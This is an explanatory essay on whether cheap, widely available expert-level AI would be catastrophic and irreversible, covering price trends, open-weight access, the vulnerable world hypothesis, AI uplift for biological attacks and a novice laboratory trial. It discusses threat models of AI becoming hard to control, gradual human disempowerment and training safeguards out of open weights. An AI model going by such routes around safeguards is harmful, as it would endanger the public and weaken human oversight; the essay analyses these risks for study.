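# Would Sudden, Cheap Access to Very Powerful AI Be a Catastrophic and Irreversible Change for Society?

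## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that get their abilities from training on very large amounts of text, images and other data, rather than from rules written by programmers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models that answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. These models keep improving, and the price of any given level of ability keeps falling.

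The claim is that if AI as good as human experts became cheap and, within a short time, available to almost anyone, the change to society would be catastrophic and irreversible. Two people can disagree about this merely because they mean different things by "access" or "irreversible", so the terms need defining before evidence can count for or against the claim.

### Very powerful

Very powerful AI means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as human experts and can act on its own for long periods. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more familiar term, but people use it too loosely for it to help much here. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes the company has reached AGI but leaves users to judge whether the GPT-6 Astra model qualifies.

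By late 2026, frontier models were closer to meeting the second half of the definition than the first. That November, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now finish test tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do worse on real work. OpenAI's agents complete 35% of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks, up from 13% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks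 from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

Such averages can mislead, though, because ability is uneven. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the word "jagged" for systems that excel at some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. A model could be bad at planning a budget and still find flaws in software faster than any human team. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that AI need not surpass people in every domain before it becomes hard to control. So a dangerous skill may become common well before AI is very powerful in the full sense, and some versions of the claim require only that such a skill become common.

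### Cheap and sudden

"The price of AI" covers models of very different strength. In November 2026, Meta charged $0.10 per million input tokens (a token is a unit of text, often a fragment of a word) for Muse Ember, a model for repetitive work, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic's top model, Claude Fable 5.2, cost $8 for the same amount, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The useful measure is the cost of a fixed level of capability, which can be tracked over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of GPT-3.5, a model from late 2022. Its performance cost $20 per million tokens at release, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04.

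Even that is a price for text, and what matters is the price of getting something done. OpenAI cut its token prices by 20% with GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results, in which the new model also outscored its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Heavy use is still expensive. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices. For the claim, "cheap" has to mean that one person or a small group can afford enough of a dangerous capability to do something with it.

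"Sudden" is also relative, since five years is a long time for a software company but a short time for a legislature. A change is sudden if the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability, is shorter than the time that defenders, courts, schools and governments need to prepare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this mismatch by compressing the technical and political history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. On that timeline, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. If only the technology speeds up, it is as if people lived through the original century awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

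That thought experiment is about the most advanced AI improving quickly, which is different from a capability spreading quickly. A company could build something extraordinary and keep it in-house for years, or a modest skill could reach everybody in a month. An intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, could connect the two. There is already some evidence of a milder effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an 11-week METR investigation, which found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in charge. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible between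 now and 2030.

### Access

There are two ways to have a powerful model, and the claim reads very differently depending on which one it means.

Most users rent access to a model. The company keeps the model on its own computers and customers send requests over the internet, so the company can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account. All the new flagships that TecAdmin lists for November 2026 work like this, and nobody outside the companies can download them. Renting also lets a company decide which customers can use which models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. OpenAI similarly limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, PYMNTS reports. That model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the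 Firefox browser during testing.

The alternative is to have a copy of the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter on their own hardware. Baidu, the Chinese search company, published the weights of a new model in the same week that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't revoke their copies by closing an account or taking down the download page, and a user with some skill can train the safeguards away.

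DNA synthesis is a parallel case. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that not everyone could buy a synthesis machine. Customers would still get their DNA, but someone could refuse an order.

The contrast is less clear in practice. Thieves can steal weights, customers can lie about who they are, and a large open-weight model needs hardware that most households lack. Still, only the release of weights is irreversible, because nobody can recall them once they are published. Even an irreversible release can do society no lasting damage.

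### Catastrophic

"Catastrophe" covers anything from a bad recession to the end of the species, so it helps to separate three degrees of harm.

Severe disruption is harm on a national or global scale from which society recovers within years. The Great Depression is a fair example. According to Bostrom, world output fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years, though he notes that there was lasting damage to trade in some models.

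He uses "civilizational devastation" to mean something much worse, an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than double the share of the population killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. No event in modern history has met the threshold worldwide, so the examples are hypothetical, such as a nuclear war that kills a quarter of humanity.

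An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) distinguishes four classes. Humanity could go extinct, survive but never reach the level of technology open to it, reach that level in a form that is dismally and permanently flawed, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards.

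The choice of threshold changes how much one has to prove. Bostrom chose devastation as his threshold in the later paper because he was asking what would justify drastic measures, such as far more surveillance, and he thought a disaster well short of extinction would be enough. Someone who accepts that reasoning can take the danger of cheap AI very seriously without believing it could end humanity.

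### Irreversible

Whether a change is catastrophic and whether it is irreversible are separate questions. Bostrom's chart of risks includes a short-lived global tyranny, which is terrible but temporary, and the loss of one beetle species, which is permanent but hardly noticed. Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first might rebuild and go on for a very long time.

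The important case for AI lies in between. Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilization and every realistic means of regaining it, though people may go on living in comfort. Nobody has to die, and GDP may well rise. This outcome would not meet Bostrom's numerical threshold for devastation, but it would still count as an existential catastrophe. Society can therefore reach the most severe of the three degrees without passing through the middle one.

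On one reading, a change is irreversible if the people who live after it have no realistic way to recover. Recovery doesn't have to mean returning to the world as it was. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people keep, or can rebuild, enough capacity for a viable future, perhaps with different institutions. Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent", but this applies to bicycles as well as bombs, so the existence of a technology isn't enough to make a change irreversible. When one group or system holds things in place for a very long time, the usual term is lock-in.

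### The links of the claim

Taken apart, the claim is a chain of five statements:

1. A dangerous capability becomes cheap.
2. It spreads before society adapts.
3. Defenses and institutions fail to contain its use.
4. The damage is very large.
5. Recovery is impossible.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar sequence, from an initial hazard to failed intervention to failed recovery, and insist that each step needs its own argument. People often treat evidence for one step as evidence for all of them. A falling price, for example, supports the first statement but not the other four.

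The full claim is true only if all five links hold, so its probability is the product of each link's probability given that the earlier ones hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all five hold is then about 17%, and the chance that the first three hold is about 34%. At 90% per link, those chances are about 59% and 73%. Someone can therefore consistently think that each link is quite likely and that the full claim is improbable.

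The arithmetic has limits, which are mostly reasons to think it understates the risk. It covers only one route to catastrophe, but there may be several, through pathogens, computer networks or war, and blocking one does not block the others. The links also share causes. The institutions that fail to contain a disaster may be the same ones society needs to recover from it, so the last link is more likely to hold once the third and fourth have.

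Quiet disempowerment does not follow the chain. It starts when people hand consequential decisions to AI systems, continues as they lose the ability to decide for themselves, and becomes permanent once they can no longer take the decisions back. No moment of very large damage occurs along the way that might lead somebody to raise the alarm. Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing over decisions does not prove that this will happen, since people may keep the right to overrule or replace the system.

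A weaker claim is that the transition to cheap, very powerful AI would be dangerous. It requires the first three links and some serious harm, perhaps no more than severe disruption, but not the fifth link. It is much easier to defend, and it may be all that a government needs to believe before it acts.

### Two opposite fears

Some people fear wide access itself, because among billions of users a few will want to do enormous harm. The best-known form of this worry is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology would bring devastation by default. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written similarly about AI.

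Others fear concentrated control, because anyone who alone controlled very powerful AI could rule everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends keeping frontier AI open to many parties, within and across countries. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has cited the risk of concentrated power as an argument for publishing model weights.

Both fears can be justified at once, which makes policy difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic vet customers for their most dangerous models. To someone with the first fear, this is a safeguard, but to someone with the second, it leaves two companies deciding who gets the strongest tools.

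## How fast does powerful AI become cheap and available to anyone?

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast, while the cost of running the best models is rising. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). But *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best models of the day on such tests was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

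The price of the best model can rise while the price of a given capability falls, because the best model of 2026 does things that no model did in 2024. The rising price affects who gets a new capability first, but how soon powerful AI becomes available to anyone depends on the falling price.

### Why the best costs more and the same costs less

The most capable models are getting more expensive to run because developers keep using more computation for each answer. Larger models need more calculation for every token, and reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, also produce far more tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which analyses 151 test runs, notes that reasoning models may generate a hundred or more times as many tokens as ordinary models on the same test. A version of o3 at its high setting cost OpenAI about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.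 Part of the apparent progress therefore comes from higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if the cost of running GPQA Diamond had stayed fixed, scores would have improved about half as fast.

Once a model reaches a given level, engineers look for cheaper ways to match it. Most of the savings come from better algorithms, which here include better training data and more efficient designs, such as the mixture of experts, which runs only part of the model for each token. To estimate this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, since any hosting firm can run them and competition keeps the markup small. After dividing out the falling price of chips, they found a gain of about threefold a year, which was more than cheaper chips added.

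Distillation means training a small model on the output of a large one. The developer has the large model answer many questions, often showing its working, and trains the small model to produce similar text. This costs much less than discovering how to produce good answers in the first place, and the small model is cheap to run afterwards. Microsoft trained Phi 4, a small model from December 2024, partly on text from larger models. According to Epoch AI's price data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, while Phi 4 cost $0.12 per million tokens and scored 53%. Distillation helps explain how such a small model could score so well, though it doesn't explain the whole gap.

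A company can also distill a competitor's model by buying enough of its answers. Most developers' terms forbid this, but a customer can spread the purchases over many accounts.

Competition accounts for the rest of the fall in price. In the MIT data, closed models fell in price somewhat faster than open ones, which suggests that their owners were also accepting lower profits. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that in the summer of 2026 the three largest AI companies all moved their prices in the same direction within weeks. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, raises the fair objection that AI companies run at a loss, so investors are paying for some of the fall. The trend in open-weight prices partly answers this objection, because firms that only host someone else's model have less reason to sell below cost. Still, price cuts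 that depend on competition or investors' money could be reversed, while those that come from better algorithms are more likely to last because the algorithms stay known.

### How fast prices fall

Published estimates of the yearly fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold. They measure different things.

The highest figures come from Epoch AI's older work, with data to early 2025. For each of six benchmarks (standard tests of ability), its researchers picked a score and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached it. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50. The median rose to 200 when they used only data from January 2024 onward. They left out reasoning models because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them.

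Gundlach and colleagues dealt with that problem by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used, to get the cost of running the whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. They attribute the difference from Epoch's older figure to the change in method, the later period, and the much larger number of models per test. Their estimate for software engineering is rough because they had only 21 price points.

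Epoch has since made a similar change to its method. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* cautions that the five-year trend in Epoch's charts relies on extrapolation for the years before 2023.

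The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. According to Roodman and Bye, it falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. This may be because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The MIT group found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. So the price of a dangerous capability would probably fall fastest just after it appears, when the fewest people have prepared for it.

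*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower decline. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, built a price index like those statistical offices use, from 21,024 posted prices and a single scale of ability fitted to 4,605 test scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant ability fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The posted prices of models already on the market fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the index's decline came from new models, and half of it occurred in two months, February and September 2025. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

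Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence against Epoch's result, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 that was also applied to earlier months, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. Zhu accepts that the data cannot test Epoch's result.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) uses a different method, grouping models by market tier. It reports that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, with prices in the economy tier halving every 1.1 years.

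If prices fall fivefold a year, AI work that costs $10,000 today would cost $2,000 after one year and $400 after two. After two years it would cost $100 if prices fall tenfold a year, and $4 if they fall fiftyfold. The table applies the same arithmetic to the main estimates.

| Estimate | What it prices | Data | Yearly fall | $10,000 job after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older measure | Tokens from the cheapest model with a given score | To early 2025 | 50 times (median) | $4 |
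| Roodman | Cheapest way to get a given score | Since 2023 | 13 times | About $59 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole test at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times | $100 to $400 |
| Zhu | Tokens at constant ability, across models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times | About $3,600 |

For dangerous access, the cheapest adequate model matters more than the typical one, because someone looking for a flaw in a piece of software needs only one model that can find it. That is a reason to prefer the Epoch and MIT figures to Zhu's main index, but not a decisive one, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models. Among models in the top quarter of ability by the standards of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell about 57% a year. That is faster than the 40% for the whole market but far short of thirteenfold.

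Test questions leak into training data, and developers tune models to well-known tests, so in all of these studies a cheap new model may match an older one on the test but do worse at the job. Epoch acknowledges this problem, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. Zhu found signs of leakage in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Dropping those six barely changed how the models ranked, but on one way of treating the scores it cut the estimated price fall from 59% a year to 32%.

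The fivefold to tenfold range seems the safest for planning. It is based on the tokens that models actually use, and thirteenfold is not far above it. The range could be too high for long, messy jobs, which are unlike multiple-choice exams, and too low for an ability that has only just appeared. A determined individual can already raise $10,000, so for work on that scale, the model's price matters less than whether its owner will let that person use it.

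### Free to download, but on what machine?

With open-weight models, no owner decides who gets access. In May 2026 the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's publications. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT cite a 2024 estimate of about a year. The two estimates suggest that the lag has shrunk, though they may not measure quite the same thing. Gundlach and colleagues also found that on GPQA Diamond in late 2025, open models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models still had the highest scores.

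Whether a person can run a downloaded model at home depends on its size. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is free to download but needs a server to run. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, runs on a home gaming graphics card. The main cost of running such a model is electricity.

People without a server can still use Kimi K3 by renting one or paying a hosting firm per token. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI on brain-wave recordings, lists the mid-2026 prices of 19 models. K2.6, an earlier Kimi model, cost $0.66 per million input tokens and $3.41 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30. A hosting firm can refuse a customer, but because the weights are open, the customer can go to another host or rent bare machines and load the model themselves.

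In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that lag holds, and the best open models overall stay about four months behind closed ones, a skill that first appears in a closed model in January will be in downloadable models by about May and on home computers by about the following January. That leaves people who patch software or write laws only about four months to adapt.

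These dates are rough for several reasons. The lag in general ability is an average over many tests, so a particular skill may arrive sooner or later. Distillation copies answers to questions that somebody thought to ask, so an open model may do well on familiar problems and badly on strange ones. Companies now hold back some of their strongest models, so defenders may have more than four months if the lag is measured from when a company first has the skill. Open models also catch up only because some developers choose to publish weights. Moonshot and Meta could stop doing so, or their governments could prevent them from publishing.

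In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because closed models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. This is surely right about customers who choose on price. But people whose requests a company would refuse have a reason to use an open model however cheap the closed one is, and the fear of wide access is entirely about this small minority.

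### Where AI is still expensive

Asking an AI a single question costs very little, but an agent working for days can be expensive because it can use an enormous number of tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord criticizes charts of the length of tasks AI can complete for leaving out the cost. Over seven years, he writes, models grew 4,000-fold in size and the tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. If cost rises as fast as task length, AI could become able to do a month-long project well before anyone can afford to use it for one.

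Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks this misreads the trend. It argues that bills have risen because models take on longer tasks, which also cost more when people do them. At the longest task length where frontier models succeed half the time, they cost roughly 3% of what a human would, and this share has not increased as models have improved. The reply is fairly convincing on affordability, but it relies on a 50% success rate. Two attempts would cost about 6% of what a human would, and someone would still have to work out which attempt succeeded. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, but expects large efficiency gains to offset some of the cost.

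Cost does become an obstacle when many agents work at once. The median OpenAI researcher uses about $2,400 of agent work a day. A campaign using a thousand times that amount for four weeks would cost about $67 million at list prices, a sum within reach of governments and large companies. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same campaign would cost about $670,000 two years later, and a criminal group could consider it. At Zhu's slower rate, it would still cost about $24 million. The disagreement between the price studies therefore matters a great deal at this scale, though it hardly matters for a $10,000 job.

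Users also have to buy time on chips, which are scarce. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Five companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and in May 2026 Epoch AI reported that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Shortages tend to keep prices up, which could explain why Zhu's index was flat in the first half of 2026, although the index can't show the cause. Concentrated ownership also gives a few companies a chance to notice and refuse a customer who wants thousands of agents for a month. This applies even to open-weight models, because running that many agents takes far more hardware than a person could keep at home.

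The shortage may ease. By October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the data centers under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Even if the shortage continues, it will limit the total amount of AI work done at once far more than it limits any one person. A group that wants ten agents for a week needs only a tiny share of the supply and will find someone willing to sell it.

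## Could one person or a small group do damage on a national or global scale?

Individuals have so far been unable to obtain the most destructive weapons. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Treaties helped limit their spread, but the main reason is the physical difficulty of making them, and another equally destructive technology might be easier to make. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is based on that possibility.

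### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, and Bostrom thinks this is luck, because nobody has been especially careful about what to invent.

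Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough to set one off. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he would have had to tell other physicists why to persuade them not to publish, and some would have worked it out anyway. A government could close the physics departments and then try to confiscate all the glass and batteries. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and curious people would be blowing up cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people end up without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone they catch with the materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb.

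The hypothesis generalises from this story. If technological development continues, Bostrom proposes, some set of capabilities will eventually make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone opposes.
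- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly when countries believe their security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Most want things like money, status and comfort, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

All three describe the present world fairly well. Changing the first two would take far more surveillance and global government, which have dangers of their own.

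Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. One reason to doubt it is that people have been inventing things for thousands of years without drawing a black ball. This record is some evidence against the hypothesis because devastation as Bostrom defines it would leave billions of witnesses. It would be much weaker evidence if a black ball always killed everyone, since nobody would be left to notice the exceptions. The record is less reassuring about AI, because for most of that time few people could get hold of the most destructive technology of their day, and cheap AI might change that.

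Nick Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the damage happens. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction make devastation extremely likely. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be an example. Type-2a covers cases where powerful actors have a strong incentive to cause mass destruction. The Cold War would have been one if either side could have safely wiped out the other's arsenal by striking first. In Type-2b, a great many people, who need not be malicious or powerful, each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to devastation. An example would be global warming several times worse than the real one. Type-0 is an accident that nobody foresaw, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

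Cheap AI that anyone can use fits Type-1 best, though AI isn't itself a weapon in the way a bomb is. It would matter mainly because it would make weapons easier to build. It could also speed up the discovery of new technologies, including ones that nobody has the skill to develop today. An arms race between governments over AI would look more like Type-2a, so AI may belong in more than one class.

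The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb if they worked at it for a year. Terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same amount of work instead produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. This is why so much of the debate about AI and small groups is about biology.

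### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei of Anthropic applies this worry to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He begins with a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy gave in 2000. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

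Amodei argues that this hasn't happened because killing on a large scale takes both ability and motive, which rarely occur in the same person. Somebody who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but usually can't do more than shoot at those nearby. Ability and motive might even be negatively correlated.

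There are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin nerve gas and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei says was beyond even their ability. Two organised groups, Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, also tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

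Very powerful AI could supply the missing ability. Amodei is less concerned about a model reciting facts than about one that guides an average person through a process lasting weeks or months and spots their mistakes, much as technical support talks a customer through a repair. The loner would then have the virologist's abilities but not the virologist's reasons to hold back.

A loner who had the means to carry out a biological attack might still not do it. Amodei calls this the best objection to his argument and says he rarely hears it. An attack might infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at particular people, and doesn't resemble the military fantasies that many violent people have. It would also take months of patience, even with help. He answers that terrorists can be patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and that a motive to kill as many people as possible needs to arise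 only once. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he is concerned about the risk added up over millions of people and several years.

### How much does rarity help?

We can estimate this risk, but only with invented numbers. Suppose a billion people have access to very powerful AI, and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, wants to cause mass death. Suppose also that AI makes between 0.1% and 10% of those 1,000 capable of a serious attack, and that each capable person has a 1% chance of succeeding in any given year. Multiplying these numbers gives *r*, the expected number of successful attacks a year. If attackers act independently, the chance of at least one success in ten years is 1 − e^(−10*r*).

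| Share of the 1,000 made capable | Capable people | Successes a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.01 | About 10% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | About 63% |
| 10% | 100 | 1 | Over 99.9% |

The answer depends on three inputs, and only the number of users is easy to check. Uncertainty about a single input is enough to move the answer from "probably not" to "almost certainly".

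Nobody knows how many people want to do damage on this scale. The historical record includes attackers who tried, but people who wanted to and lacked the means mostly left no trace. The number could also change. Bostrom expects that the first attack of a new kind would bring imitators by showing others what is possible.

The share of would-be attackers made capable depends on how good the AI is, whether it refuses, and what else an attacker needs. Experiments can measure parts of this. The yearly chance of success is the hardest to estimate, because no attacker of this sort has yet used a contagious agent. If each of the three unknown inputs could be ten times higher or lower than the value chosen here, the yearly rate could be a thousand times higher or lower.

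The calculation therefore can't show how likely an attack is. It does show why the risk can be serious even if almost nobody would attempt one: when a billion people have access, one in a million is still a thousand people. If safeguards cut the number of capable people tenfold, the ten-year chance falls from about 10% to 1% in the top row, but only from near certainty to 63% in the bottom row.

The size of each attack matters as much as the number. Ten successful attacks that each killed a million people would cause less than 1% of the deaths needed to meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Meeting it would take far more successful attacks, or one that released something that keeps spreading by itself.

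All of this also assumes the inputs stay the same for ten years, but models would improve, vaccines and policing might too, and the attackers could learn from each other's failures.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on what share of people AI could make capable of such damage comes from a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory work. Over eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety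 classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous output) switched off. Nobody gave them instructions for the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). On this measure, the trial found no uplift, researchers' term for how much better people do with AI than with the tools they already had.

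However, the trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rates they saw, they calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped somewhat, though it may not have helped at all, and it probably didn't triple the chance of success.

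Anthropic's estimate is higher. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 the company's measurements suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's interval includes a doubling but not a tripling. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, and Amodei's essay doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at its figure, so the trial deserves more weight for the models it tested.

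Some of the trial's results support an old objection to fears about AI and biology, that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill which no text can teach. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it's easier to copy a technique after seeing somebody do it. Participants who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

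Yet 55% of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. With AI, 69% managed it, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Nearly everyone failed the later tasks. In one of them, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could correct these errors of knowledge even if users' manual skills didn't improve. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though this rarely led to a finished product.

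The trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate, and note that specialised biology systems had already improved on the errors they saw. People are also getting better at using AI. Nobody has yet repeated the trial with current models, and a repeat could produce a very different result from the modest effect found in 2025.

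In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack would be. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. It would be a mistake to use the 5% or 6% completion rate in the calculation above.

Sceptics also point to the difficulty of obtaining materials. Companies make DNA to order, and in an MIT study that Amodei cites, 36 out of 38 filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no federal rule in the United States required them to screen orders for pathogens. This barrier was therefore lower than many people assume, although making a weapon takes much more than DNA. Amodei supports mandatory screening in addition to safeguards on AI. Unlike those safeguards, screening works however freely the relevant AI model circulates.

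AI companies have had to act before this evidence was settled. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, because its tests suggested that models were getting close to a dangerous level. By January 2026, Amodei believed that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process of making a biological weapon. Nobody has demonstrated that capability. The protections include classifiers, which account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Amodei worries that competitors will leave them out to save money, since nothing requires companies to keep them.

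### Attacks on computer networks

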